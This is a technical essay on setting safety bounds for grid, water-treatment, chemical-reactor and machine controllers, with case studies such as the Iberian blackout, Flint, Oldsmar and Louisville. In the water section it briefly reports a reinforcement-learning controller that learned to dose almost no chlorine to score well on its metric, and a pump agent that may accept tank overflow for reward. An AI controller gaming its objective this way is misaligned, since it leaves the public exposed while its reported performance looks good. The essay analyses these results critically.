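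The voltage then rises by an amount that depends on the grid's strength at that point, measured as short-circuit power. As a fraction of nominal voltage, the rise is roughly the lost absorption divided by the short-circuit power. With an assumed short-circuit power of 10,000 MVA, losing 165 megavars of absorption raises the voltage by 1.65%, or 6.6 kV on a 400 kV grid.

Albustami and Taha give a condition for this rise to set off the next relay. When plant $j$ disconnects, an instantaneous relay at plant $i$ operates if

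$$\frac{S_{ij}\,Q_j}{n_i} \ge V_i^{\text{trip}} - V_i.$$

Here $Q_j$ is the reactive power that plant $j$ was absorbing, and $S_{ij}$ is the voltage rise at plant $i$'s grid connection for each megavar of absorption lost at $j$. The transformer ratio $n_i$ converts that rise to the voltage at the relay, and the right-hand side is the relay's remaining headroom. If each disconnection adds 5 kV and a neighbouring plant has 8 kV of headroom, the neighbour stays connected after the first disconnection and trips on the second. The grid then loses the neighbour's absorption as well.

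The power lines made this worse. A line absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current and produces it in proportion to the square of its voltage. When a plant in the south-west disconnected, the long lines that had carried its output carried less current. A 20% drop in current cuts a line's absorption by 36% but barely changes its production.

Automatic load disconnection then raised the voltage further. It was the correct response to falling frequency, and Power Magazine reports that it worked as designed. But it cut off motors and other loads that had also been absorbing reactive power, and it left the lines more lightly loaded. According to Bialek, voltage rose, more generators were lost and frequency fell further. In the panel's simulations, more inertia did not prevent the collapse, and Iberia still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

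Actions that are safe locally can therefore be unsafe together. The relays protected their plants, the operators damped the oscillations, and the load disconnection countered the falling frequency. Nearly all of these actions would have passed a check against their own bounds, but no check covered how much each one reduced the headroom left for the rest of the grid.

Albustami and Taha propose such a check. For each possible next event, their method computes the voltage at every overvoltage relay and searches for fast reactive-power actions that would keep each voltage below the relay's trip setting. On a simulated 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the relays' time window. The method requires each relay's measurement point and trip voltage, and it does not certify a plant as safe if those data are too poor,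 which could be the case for a large share of plants on a real grid.

### Where the limits went wrong

Spain's 435 kV ceiling came from a 1998 rule, according to Digital Substation. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The gap between the ceiling and the voltage at which generators could disconnect was therefore either zero or 5 kV. In the example above, losing one Granada-sized plant raises the voltage by 6.6 kV. A ceiling of 420 kV would have left a gap of 15 to 20 kV. At 434 kV the Spanish grid was within its operating limit but probably well outside any invariant region.

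The Granada relay shows a different error, limiting the voltage at one point when the equipment responds to the voltage at another. The relay measured the voltage on the transformer's 220 kV side. Transformers correct their output voltage by moving taps, but they typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step. Until its taps move, a transformer set to deliver 1.05 p.u. when the grid is at 400 kV will deliver about 1.10 p.u. when the grid reaches 417.9 kV.

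Data from inverter manufacturers showed that many small rooftop solar units also tripped on overvoltage, and Enlit World reports that they were sensitive even when the transmission voltage was acceptable. Grid operators could not see or control most of these units, which are below 1 MW each. The 317 MW rise in net demand before the Granada trip may have come from rooftop panels disconnecting, a real increase in consumption, or both.

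Some plants also disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Digital Substation counts at least ten such disconnections. Some relays were set to trip below the required voltage, and some tripped instantly where a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. A controller that relied on the published ride-through limits would have overestimated how much generation would stay connected.

Most Spanish renewable plants could not help lower the voltage because the rules required them to run at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power in constant proportion to their real power. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 megavars for every 100 MW it produces, so when the large plants reduced output by 500 MW, they stopped absorbing about 100 megavars just as the voltage was rising. According to Balkan Green Energy News, solar industry associations said that photovoltaic plants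 could already control voltage but regulations did not allow it. Portugal required its plants to control voltage.

Conventional power stations had to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but the rule was loose. Albustami and Taha explain that a station complied if at least 9 of 12 samples in an hour were satisfactory, and that the rule did not explicitly set a speed of response. Twelve samples an hour is one every five minutes, so the final 90 seconds could fall between two of them. A station could also miss its target for a quarter of every hour and still comply.

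About 58% of shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand, which was too slow. The remaining reactors had enough capacity to make a difference, but control authority also depends on how quickly equipment can act.

### The dispute over responsibility and the changes since

The panel did not assign liability, and the parties blame one another. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said its daily planning had assumed that all generators would meet their legal obligations. In its June 2025 report, the Spanish government ruled out a cyberattack and found several causes, including miscalculations by the operator, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

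EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, describes a systemic problem with voltage control. It points out that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, and that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. One unit in Andalusia had dropped out the evening before. According to Gouverneur, Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then ran security assessments in the morning and decided that it did not need to replace the unit for the rest of the day.

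These accounts are compatible, because Red Eléctrica planned with few voltage-controlling units and assumed that they would all perform, but several did not. Bialek calls the units' failure non-compliance, while Albustami and Taha note that the panel reported the shortfall without deciding whether it broke the rules. In April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones.

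The blackout also fed a political argument about renewable energy. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said at the report's launch that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The evidence supports this, although renewable plants running at a fixed power factor were a large part of the voltage-control problem.

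The panel's main recommendations address the faults directly:

- Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV.
- Generators should control voltage wherever possible instead of holding a fixed power factor, and should smooth rapid changes in output.
- Grid operators should automate their shunt reactors and monitor reactive power reserves in real time.
- Grid operators should check generators' relay settings, and new rules should require small solar units to ride through high voltage.
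- Emergency plans should respond to fast voltage changes as well as to falling frequency.

The recommendations are voluntary. Bialek reports that by June 2026 the Spanish operator had begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage, and Spain had adopted further rules on voltage control and grid stability. While this change is under way, anyone modelling the Spanish grid has to know which mode each plant uses, because a plant can steady or disturb the voltage depending on its mode.

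### The North Macedonian blackout three weeks later

On 18 May 2025, high voltage blacked out North Macedonia. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) describes a 400 kV network that was lightly loaded at night and had no shunt reactors. Overvoltage relays disconnected two of the transformers that feed the 110 kV network at 02:26. Operators reconnected both within half an hour, but one tripped again at 02:59 and the other at 03:34. By 04:59 the 400 kV and 110 kV networks had separated completely, and the country lost about 485 MW of load.

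The North Macedonia case only partly resembles Iberia. In both, relays cut off supply by disconnecting equipment to protect it from high voltage, and the emergency plan dealt mainly with low frequency. But the relays in North Macedonia disconnected transformers rather than a chain of generators, and the sequence took two and a half hours instead of 90 seconds.

The voltage limit also failed in a different way in North Macedonia, which had the stricter 420 kV ceiling but consistently exceeded it. From mid-April its grid passed even the short-term limit of 440 kV almost daily, and on the day of the blackout several substations approached 450 kV. A regional security analysis had predicted that every 400 kV node in the country would exceed its voltage limit, yet the grid still counted as N-1 secure because that classification was based only on power flows. Operators had already disconnected a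 line and adjusted transformer taps, and had few other ways to lower the voltage. The country has since ordered a 150-megavar reactor with automatic voltage control, due to enter service by 2027.

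## Choosing bounds for drinking water: disinfection, contaminants and pressure

A grid controller can read frequency and voltage many times a second. A waterworks controller can read tank levels and chlorine nearly as easily, but the contaminants that matter most to health, such as bacteria and lead, usually require a laboratory test, and people have drunk the water by the time the result arrives. An engineer therefore has to decide, for each limit in the regulations, whether a controller can follow it directly or only through a proxy that an instrument can measure.

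### Which limits a controller can follow in real time

Instruments continuously measure tank level, pressure, flow, pH, chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness, in nephelometric turbidity units, or NTU). Most microbes, metals and disinfection by-products have to be measured from a sample in a laboratory. US federal regulations (eCFR) allow a laboratory to start a test for coliform bacteria, the usual sign of contamination, up to 8 hours after the sample is collected. The bacteria then need about a day to grow. A plant that supplies 200 cubic metres an hour can deliver about 6,400 cubic metres before the result is known.

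The US values below come from the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*, a page it updated in August 2026, and from eCFR's *§ 141.72 Disinfection*. The World Health Organization's (WHO) values come from *Microbial aspects*, a chapter of its 2026 guidelines. The European values for lead and haloacetic acids come from *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020), and the one for trihalomethanes comes from legalblog.ie's *Drinking Water [EU]*. Trihalomethanes and haloacetic acids are the two main groups of chlorination by-products.

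| Quantity | Result available in | US limit | WHO or EU value | How the US limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine leaving the plant | Minutes | At least 0.2 mg/L | | Never lower for more than 4 hours |
| Chlorine in the pipes, minimum | Minutes, where there is a sensor | Detectable | WHO: 0.2 mg/L | Undetectable in at most 5% of a month's samples; two months in a row above that is a violation |
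| Chlorine in the pipes, maximum | Minutes, where there is a sensor | 4.0 mg/L | | Running annual average |
| Turbidity after conventional filtration | Minutes | 0.3 NTU, with a ceiling of 1 NTU | WHO: below 1 NTU for effective disinfection | 0.3 for 95% of a month's samples; the ceiling at all times |
| Total trihalomethanes | Days | 80 µg/L | EU: 100 µg/L | Annual average at each sampling location |
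| Five haloacetic acids | Days | 60 µg/L | EU: 60 µg/L | Annual average at each sampling location |
| Lead | Days | 15 µg/L; 10 µg/L from 1 November 2027 | EU: 10 µg/L; 5 µg/L by 12 January 2036 | At most 10% of sampled taps above it |

A number copied from the official regulations can still be the wrong bound. The definitions in eCFR's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* already give the US lead level as 10 µg/L, although utilities don't have to meet it until late 2027. The rule may also change. A federal court heard the water utilities' challenge to it on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026).

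### Averages, percentiles and their proxies

Of the US limits in the table, only the 1 NTU turbidity ceiling can be checked by comparing a single reading with a number. Checking the chlorine minimum at the plant exit also requires timing how long the level stays low, much like the ride-through limits on the grid. The other limits apply to a month or a year of samples, or to a group of houses, so the state of the water system at any one moment can't meet or break them.

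Suppose that one location has trihalomethane results of 40, 60, 120 and 80 µg/L over four quarters. The average is 75, so the location complies, although the summer result was half as high again as the limit. EPA's *Comprehensive Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rules (Stage 1 and Stage 2)* (2016) adds an early warning that counts the latest quarter twice:

$$\frac{Q_1 + Q_2 + 2Q_3}{4}$$

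In summer this gives (40 + 60 + 240) / 4 = 85 µg/L, which is above 80, so the utility must review its operations. A controller can use the same limit to cap the next quarter. The first three quarters total 220, so the fourth may not exceed 100 if the four-quarter average is to stay within 80. But the controller can't read the trihalomethane level, so it has to estimate it from the chlorine dose, the temperature, the organic matter in the water and the time the water spends in the pipes. When the river changes, the estimate drifts from the true level, and nobody can detect the error until the next quarter's samples.

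For chlorine, the obvious substitute is to apply the annual average limit of 4.0 mg/L to every reading. This is stricter than the rule, under which one month at 6 mg/L and eleven at 3.8 would comply. The rule also deliberately lets utilities exceed 4.0 mg/L for as long as they need to protect public health, according to the reprint of the regulation on CustomsMobile. A controller with a hard ceiling would block the extra dose during a contamination emergency, so a person needs a way to lift the ceiling.

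Turbidity and disinfectant exposure are the two main proxies for microbes. WHO associates meeting the 0.3 and 1 NTU limits for filtered water with removing 99.9% of *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that chlorine does not kill effectively, but only 90 to 99% of viruses. Laboratory tests for indicator bacteria are also proxies, and WHO warns that pathogens can be present at harmful levels even when a test finds no *E. coli*.

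The lead limit is the hardest to translate into a bound. Lead mostly enters the water after it leaves the plant, from service lines, solder and taps, and the amount varies from house to house. A utility can sample 100 taps, find 400 µg/L in ten of them, and still not exceed the action level. At the plant, the engineer can bound pH and the dose of a corrosion inhibitor such as phosphate, which forms a protective layer inside the pipes. Those readings indicate how corrosive the water is on average, but not which houses have lead pipes or whether flakes of lead have broken loose in one of them.

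### Disinfection credit: concentration multiplied by time

Chlorine needs time to kill microbes, so a chlorine reading alone does not measure disinfection. Regulators multiply the concentration $C$, in mg/L, by the contact time $T$, in minutes. US rules require treatment to remove or inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia*, a parasite that is hard to kill with chlorine, and 99.99% of viruses. Where disinfection alone must do this for *Giardia*, the condition is

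$$\sum_i \frac{C_i T_i}{CT_{99.9,i}} \ge 1,$$

where each $i$ is a stretch of the plant between two chlorine measurements and $CT_{99.9}$ is the tabulated exposure that inactivates 99.9% of *Giardia* under the conditions there. The operator measures $C$ at the end of each stretch, where it is lowest.

WHO lists the chlorine exposure needed to inactivate 99% of organisms as 0.04 to 0.08 mg·min/L for bacteria, 2 to 30 for viruses and 25 to 245 for protozoa, mainly *Giardia*. Much of the range for *Giardia* comes from temperature and pH, so a dose that is enough in summer may be too low in winter.

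Contact time also depends on the pumps. For a pipe, the eCFR defines it as the internal volume divided by the maximum hourly flow. Suppose water passes through 100 cubic metres of pipe before the first customer, at 200 cubic metres an hour and with 1.2 mg/L of chlorine. Then $T$ is 30 minutes and $CT$ is 36. If conditions that day require a $CT$ of 30, the plant has some margin. If a pumping controller raises the flow to 300 cubic metres an hour at the same chlorine concentration, $T$ falls to 20 minutes and $CT$ to 24, so the water is under-disinfected. Meeting the requirement at that flow takes 1.5 mg/L of chlorine.

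An energy-saving controller that lets a contact tank fall to half its level roughly halves the contact time. Some water also crosses a tank much faster than average, so the regulations require a tracer study, in which engineers add a harmless substance at the inlet and time its arrival at the outlet. Because contact time depends on both tank level and flow, the limits on the two form a single bound, and the pumping and dosing teams must set them together.

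### Chlorine decay and the by-product limit

Chlorine keeps reacting after the water leaves the plant, with organic matter and with the pipe walls. Engineers often approximate the loss as exponential:

$$C(t) = C_0\, e^{-kt}$$

With $C_0$ = 1.0 mg/L and $k$ = 0.05 per hour, 0.30 mg/L remains after 24 hours and 0.17 mg/L after 36. The concentration at the plant exit stays at five times the 0.2 mg/L minimum, while the concentration at a tap 36 hours away is below WHO's value. To deliver 0.2 mg/L there, the plant has to dose to 1.2 mg/L. The controller also can't correct a mistake quickly, because a change in dose takes 36 hours to reach that tap.

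Both numbers in the exponent can change. The decay rate $k$ rises in warm water, and the water's age rises when people use less of it. If $k$ rises to 0.08 per hour, even the tap 24 hours away gets only 0.15 mg/L.

Raising the dose has a cost, which EPA's *MDBP Rules* describes as a major challenge for water suppliers: disinfectants react with natural material in the water to form by-products that may themselves harm health. The tap at the end of the longest pipe tends to have both the least chlorine and the most trihalomethanes, because the reactions that consume one produce the other. Suppose that each milligram of chlorine consumed produces $Y$ micrograms of trihalomethanes. Staying above 0.2 mg/L of chlorine and below 80 µg/L of by-products then requires

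$$C_0 e^{-kt} \ge 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad Y C_0 (1 - e^{-kt}) \le 80.$$

A dose can meet both bounds only if $e^{kt} \le 1 + 400/Y$. With an assumed yield of 50 and $k$ = 0.05, the water can be at most about 44 hours old, at a dose of 1.8 mg/L. At $k$ = 0.08, the limit falls to 27 hours. No dosing controller at the plant can satisfy both bounds for water older than the limit.

The solution is to change the system, for example by adding a second injection point halfway along the 44-hour pipe. The plant can then dose to 0.6 mg/L, let the chlorine fall to 0.2, and raise it to 0.6 again. The water consumes 0.8 mg/L of chlorine in total instead of 1.6, which halves the by-products to 40 µg/L. Removing organic matter before chlorination also helps. EPA requires conventional filtration plants that draw on surface water to remove 15 to 50% of the organic matter, depending on the source, unless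 they meet alternative criteria. Disinfection then depends partly on the removal stage, and WHO notes that if removal fails, disinfection can weaken while by-products increase.

### Pressure, and why shutting off is not always safe

WHO links outbreaks of waterborne disease to low pressure and intermittent supply. Water leaks out of a cracked main while the pressure inside is higher than outside. If the pressure inside falls below the pressure outside, dirty groundwater can flow in through the same crack, and chlorine measurements at the plant won't detect it. Many US states therefore require at least 20 psi (about 1.4 bar) throughout the network.

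The minimum pressure bound has to hold where pressure is lowest, which is often at the highest point in the network. Each metre of elevation lowers pressure by 1.42 psi, so a controller that maintains 60 psi at the pump delivers only about 17 psi to a house 30 metres uphill, before accounting for friction in the pipes.

Too much pressure bursts pipes. When a valve suddenly stops water moving at 1 metre a second, the pressure jumps by the water's density times the wave speed times the change in velocity. In a metal pipe with a wave speed of about 1,000 metres a second, this is around 1 megapascal, or 145 psi. The wave can also reflect as a drop in pressure that pulls groundwater into the pipe. These changes are often so brief that a sensor reporting every five minutes will probably miss them, so engineers limit both the pressure and how fast valves and pumps may change. On a 2-kilometre pipe,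 the wave takes 4 seconds to travel to the far end and back, and a valve should take considerably longer than that to close.

Pressure also complicates the choice of a safe state, because shutting off the supply can empty a main, which then can't feed hydrants and lets contamination in. The US rule in the eCFR gives utilities that don't filter their water two options: backup disinfection equipment with its own power supply, or an automatic shut-off when chlorine falls below 0.2 mg/L. If the state regulator decides that a shut-off would endanger health or interfere with firefighting, the utility must install the backup equipment.

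### Flint: harm beyond the plant's own limits

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated lake water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River. Flint did not add the phosphate that Detroit had used to control corrosion. The river water was also more corrosive, partly because it contained more chloride, and the plant added still more by using ferric chloride to remove organic matter. The protective layer in the pipes broke down, and lead from service lines and household plumbing entered the water.

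A controller could have always kept the plant's turbidity, chlorine and pH within their usual limits without preventing this. The water contained very little lead when it left the plant. The controller also needed a minimum for the corrosion inhibitor, which the plant could have measured and enforced on the first day.

The percentile limit was slow to reveal Flint's lead problem. The city's official result for the first half of 2015 was 11 µg/L, below the action level of 15, but only because the city had dropped two high samples on the state's advice. Virginia Tech researchers tested homes that summer and found at least 25 µg/L in a tenth of them. The city returned to Detroit's water that October.

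Flint's chlorine and by-product limits also came into conflict. After bacteria appeared in the pipes in the summer of 2014, the city added more chlorine and then exceeded the trihalomethane limit. Meanwhile, the corroding iron mains consumed chlorine before the water reached the taps. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, killed at least 12 people in the area in 2014 and 2015. Later research linked the outbreak to low chlorine in the pipes, although the share due to the change of water source is disputed. EPA sets no limit for *Legionella*, the bacterium responsible, because it believes that treatment for *Giardia* and viruses also controls *Legionella*. That treatment takes place at the plant, but *Legionella* can multiply afterwards in pipes and in the hot-water systems of buildings.

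### Oldsmar: a setpoint that a dosing limit would have refused

On 5 February 2021, the setpoint for sodium hydroxide at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, rose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Plants use small amounts of this caustic chemical to raise pH and reduce corrosion. An operator noticed the change and reversed it immediately. The county sheriff said that an intruder had used the plant's remote-access software, and that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and would have had to pass further checks.

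The cause is now disputed. In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager called the event an employee's mistake, and the FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. In either case, a dosing limit of 200 mg/L in the PLC would have blocked the new setpoint.

The pump's capacity probably limited the dose too. At a plant that treats 4,000 cubic metres a day, a dose of 100 mg/L takes 400 kilograms of sodium hydroxide daily, and 11,100 mg/L takes 44 tonnes, which a pump sized for the normal dose could not deliver. An intruder who can rewrite the PLC's program can remove its dosing limit but cannot increase the pump's capacity. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that earlier estimates had undercounted the PLCs reachable from the internet by a factor of up to 37, and that nearly 96% of the devices they identified used protocols linked to recently disclosed critical vulnerabilities.

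But a limit wide enough for normal operation will also accept some harmful doses. At 200 mg/L, the extra 100 mg/L of sodium hydroxide would raise water with little natural buffering above pH 11. The dosing limit therefore needs a second bound, on the pH measured after mixing. This bound also covers cases where a pump delivers more than the controller commanded.

### Learned control of dosing and pumping

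Research on learned control of water networks relies heavily on EPANET, EPA's public simulator, because utilities can't let an untrained program experiment on their customers. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) evolved neural networks that inject chlorine at five points in a simulated water network. Every five minutes, these controllers receive readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters. They should keep chlorine between 0.2 and 0.4 mg/L. The simulator occasionally adds pathogens or organic matter at a location the controllers can't observe directly.

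The results are for one three-day scenario that the controllers had not encountered in training. Lower scores are better:

| Controller | Violations of the chlorine band | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant injection, 10 mg/L | 0.105 | 5.16 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.114 | 5.16 |
| Constant injection, 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 3.61 |
| Preferred evolved controller | 0.463 | 3.63 |
| Random injection, up to 10,000 mg/L | 16.7 | 0.11 |

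The reinforcement-learning controller had learned to inject almost no chlorine. The incoming water already contained 0.4 to 0.6 mg/L, so this kept most readings near the band but left no reserve for a contamination event. The preferred controller had about 30% lower infection risk but four times the violation score. A safety filter that strictly enforced the band would therefore have made the simulated public less safe. Infection risk was not among the training objectives because contamination occurred at random. The conflict between the band and infection risk probably also comes partly from the choice of band, whose upper limit of 0.4 mg/L is a tenth of the US maximum.

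Pumping studies use simpler bounds. *WaterAdmin* (2026) has AI agents set pump speeds on a standard 97-node test network and leaves the pumps at the tanks to the simulator's built-in rules. In the simulation, customers receive their full demand at 60 psi. Below that, supply falls with the square root of the pressure, so at 30 psi they get 71%. The agents may choose any speed from 0.3 to 3 times the base speed. This range is a poor model for a real safety bound because a pump's pressure rises with the square of its speed, so running at three times the base speed would give about nine times the normal pressure at the pump.

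In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test environments for reinforcement learning, an agent controls the pumps of a simulated town and earns a reward for meeting demand while avoiding tank overflow. The agent outperformed the rule-based controllers, and its results varied less. But overflow only lowers its score, so it may risk some overflow to serve more customers.

*A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) describes a controller that calculates its actions from a model instead of learning them. It chooses the plan with the lowest electricity cost among those that keep every tank level and pump flow within limits under every disturbance in an assumed set. This requirement is much closer to the invariant region defined for the town's tank, though a burst main could draw more water than the engineers assumed.

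## Choosing bounds for machines and chemical processes

The limits for a reactor or a machine may need to be lower than the maximum values on its nameplate. Those values are what the equipment can withstand, and a process can pass the point where the controller is able to bring it back long before it reaches them. These limits look easier to choose than limits for drinking water because temperature, pressure and speed are quick to measure and the manufacturer usually provides maximum values.

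### When a reaction outruns its cooling

Many reactions give off heat, and heat speeds them up. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that heat generation doubles with every 10 °C rise. Heat removal rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and its coolant.

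Suppose that a reaction produces 100 kW at 80 °C. The coolant is at 50 °C, and the cooling system can remove 5 kW for each degree by which the reactor is hotter than the coolant. The heat produced, $G$, and the most that cooling can remove, $R$, are then

$$G(T) = 100 \times 2^{(T-80)/10} \quad \text{and} \quad R(T) = 5\,(T-50).$$

| Reactor temperature | Heat produced | Most that cooling can remove |
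|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 100 kW | 150 kW |
| 90 °C | 200 kW | 200 kW |
| 100 °C | 400 kW | 250 kW |
| 150 °C | 12,800 kW | 500 kW |

At 80 °C the controller can still cool the reactor. At 90 °C full cooling removes heat only as fast as the reaction produces it, and above that the temperature rises whatever the controller does. If the vessel's nameplate limit is 150 °C, every reading between 90 °C and 150 °C is within that limit even though the reactor is already outside its invariant region.

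There is also less time to act than the early temperature rise suggests. If the mixture stores as much heat as 5 tonnes of water and the cooling fails at 80 °C, the reactor takes about 25 minutes to reach 90 °C but only another 25 to reach 150 °C. Emergency cooling has to take effect before what the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Technical Process Safety Seminar* calls the "time of no return", after which the reactor keeps heating even if the cooling comes back.

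The 90 °C boundary isn't a constant either:

- If the coolant warms to 60 °C, the boundary falls to 80 °C, the normal operating temperature. With coolant above about 61 °C, cooling can't keep up at any temperature.
- If the reaction gives off 20% more heat than expected and deposits on the cooling surface cut heat transfer by 20%, the boundary also falls to 80 °C.
- If the company builds the same reactor twice as large in every dimension, it holds eight times the mixture but has only four times the cooling surface. The boundary falls to 70 °C.

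Spare cooling capacity is a better quantity to bound. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (Zhou and Matias, 2026) does this for reactors into which the plant feeds an ingredient gradually. The controller slows the feed when the temperature loop requests too much cooling. It uses the requested cooling instead of the valve position because the valve is fully open whether the reactor needs 101% or 150% of the available cooling.

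Zhou and Matias also prove, under stated assumptions, that the fastest possible batch never uses cooling while it is below its temperature limit. A controller rewarded for short batches will therefore tend to run at the limit, so the engineer has to build the safety margin into the limit rather than rely on the controller to leave one.

They tested the design on a simulated industrial polymer reactor that should run at about 78 °C. In ten batches with 20% more reaction heat and 20% less heat transfer, a predictive controller that still assumed the original values let the reactor reach its 100 °C trip temperature every time. Their controller completed all ten batches within limits, as did a predictive controller that updated its model from measurements. When they tripled the sensor noise and doubled the actuators' response times, both successful controllers exceeded the temperature limit by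 0.3 to 0.4 °C.

### Why a heat balance can miss a runaway

The balance of 200 kW against 200 kW leaves out the amount of unreacted material, which matters because a cold reactor can be dangerous too. If the plant keeps feeding a reactor that is too cold to react quickly, the ingredient accumulates and may later react all at once. The temperature it could then reach has to stay below the one at which the mixture starts to decompose:

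$$T + \Delta T_{\text{unreacted}} \le T_{\text{decomposition}}$$

Here $\Delta T_{\text{unreacted}}$ is the temperature rise that the accumulated material would cause if it all reacted with no cooling. If a decomposition starts at 140 °C, a reactor at 70 °C with a $\Delta T_{\text{unreacted}}$ of 60 degrees is closer to it than a reactor at 90 °C with a $\Delta T_{\text{unreacted}}$ of 10 degrees, because the first could reach 130 °C without cooling and the second only 100 °C.

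Ball and Gray (2012), in *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, use a model of continuous nitroglycerine production to show that more cooling can make a reactor less stable. A published heat balance had indicated safe operation, with the reactor steady at about 8 °C. When they lowered the coolant temperature below −16 °C, the reactor temperature began to swing by itself, and with coolant at −23 °C it peaked at about 22 °C. A steady heat balance can't reveal these swings because it doesn't track how the reactant builds up and is consumed. The simple example above therefore gives a necessary condition for safety, but a continuous reactor also needs a stability analysis.

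### Louisville: a safe limit copied from the nameplate

On 12 November 2024 a reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the plant's "safe operating limits" for the reactor were simply its nameplate values, 355 °F (179 °C) and 75 psi (5.2 bar). In laboratory tests, the mixture's largest self-heating reaction started at 243 °F (117 °C), below both the temperature limit and the plant's normal setpoint of 300 °F (149 °C).

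Ordinary batches stayed under control partly because evaporating water carried heat out through a vent. On the day of the explosion, the vent valve closed and would not reopen.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:39 | The vent valve closes and the pressure passes its 12 psi setpoint; steam keeps heating the reactor |
| 14:47 | The temperature passes 300 °F and the PLC shuts off the steam |
| 14:48 | Cooling water starts at 305 °F; the temperature rise slows, then resumes |
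| 14:54 | The pressure reaches the 75 psi limit and the emergency relief system opens |
| 14:56 | The temperature reaches the 355 °F limit |
| 14:57 | The reactor bursts, after a last recorded peak of 237 psi |

When the pressure reached its limit, the workers had about three and a half minutes to get out. The plant had no alarm on that limit, and they stayed to find the fault. The relief system worked as designed, but it would have needed to be four times larger to relieve the pressure.

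Lowering the temperature limit to 243 °F would have stopped the plant from making its product. The controller needed a bound that combined temperature with heat removal, since 300 °F was acceptable only while the vent was working. The PLC kept the steam on for eight minutes with the pressure above its setpoint because its heating rule used only the temperature. A rule to cut the steam whenever the pressure stayed high despite an open-vent command would have prevented that extra heating, but this might not have been enough, as CSB says only that the steam may have contributed.

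The margin between normal operation and a runaway reaction was also small at T2 Laboratories in Florida, where a reactor exploded in 2007. PCI Magazine's *CSB Releases Final Report on T2 Laboratories Explosion* reports that an unintended second reaction began above 390 °F (199 °C), slightly higher than the normal production temperature. The reactor burst about ten minutes after staff reported a cooling problem.

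### Keeping people away from moving machines

A light curtain stops a machine when someone breaks its beams. It has to stand far enough from the danger that the machine stops before the person arrives. The current international standard for this distance is ISO 13855, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its formula:

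$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z$$

$S$ is the separation distance and $K$ is the person's approach speed. $T$ is the total time from detection until the machine is safe, including the electronics' delay. $D_{DS}$ is how far a body part can reach past the guard before triggering it, and $Z$ covers effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

For a person walking at 1,600 mm/s and a total stopping time of 0.3 seconds, $KT$ is 480 mm. If an arm can reach 850 mm between widely spaced beams before the guard reacts, the distance becomes 1,330 mm. For hands and arms, the standard speed is 2,000 mm/s, which gives 600 mm before allowances. If the result exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate at 1,600 mm/s, but the distance must be at least 500 mm. Here the recalculation gives 480 mm, so the designer uses 500 mm.

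These distances depend on how the machine moves, which an AI controller might change. Suppose the 0.3 seconds consist of 0.1 for detection and 0.2 for braking. If the controller makes the machine 50% faster and the brakes slow it at the same rate, braking takes 0.3 seconds and $KT$ rises to 640 mm. The light curtain is then too close. The controller therefore needs upper limits on speed and load, set at the values the engineer used to determine the stopping time.

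If the dangerous part moves towards the person, its own travel adds to the distance. A robot arm approaching at 1,000 mm/s covers 100 mm during detection and another 100 mm while braking, so the total before allowances is 680 mm. At 1,500 mm/s, the total is 1,015 mm. The 2024 standard includes this term and also covers systems that continually adjust a machine's speed to its distance from people. Its approach speeds do not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4,000 mm/s covers 1,200 mm in 0.3 seconds. The standard applies to people aged 14 and over.

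Collaborative robots share a workspace with people, sometimes without a fence. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 now includes the rules for them that used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. The methods it allows include speed and separation monitoring, which uses the distance calculation; hand guiding, where a person leads the robot; and power and force limiting, which permits contact but limits how hard the robot can press or strike. The bound has to cover pressure as well as force, because 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres may be harmless, while the same force on the tip of a screwdriver can pierce skin. If an AI system chooses which tool or part the robot picks up, the bound has to change with the choice.

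### Overspeed and compressor surge

A spinning rotor has a speed limit because the stress in it rises with the square of its speed. At 110% of normal speed, the stress is 121% of normal. The overspeed trip must act below the speed at which the rotor could fail, because the machine keeps accelerating while the fuel or steam valve closes.

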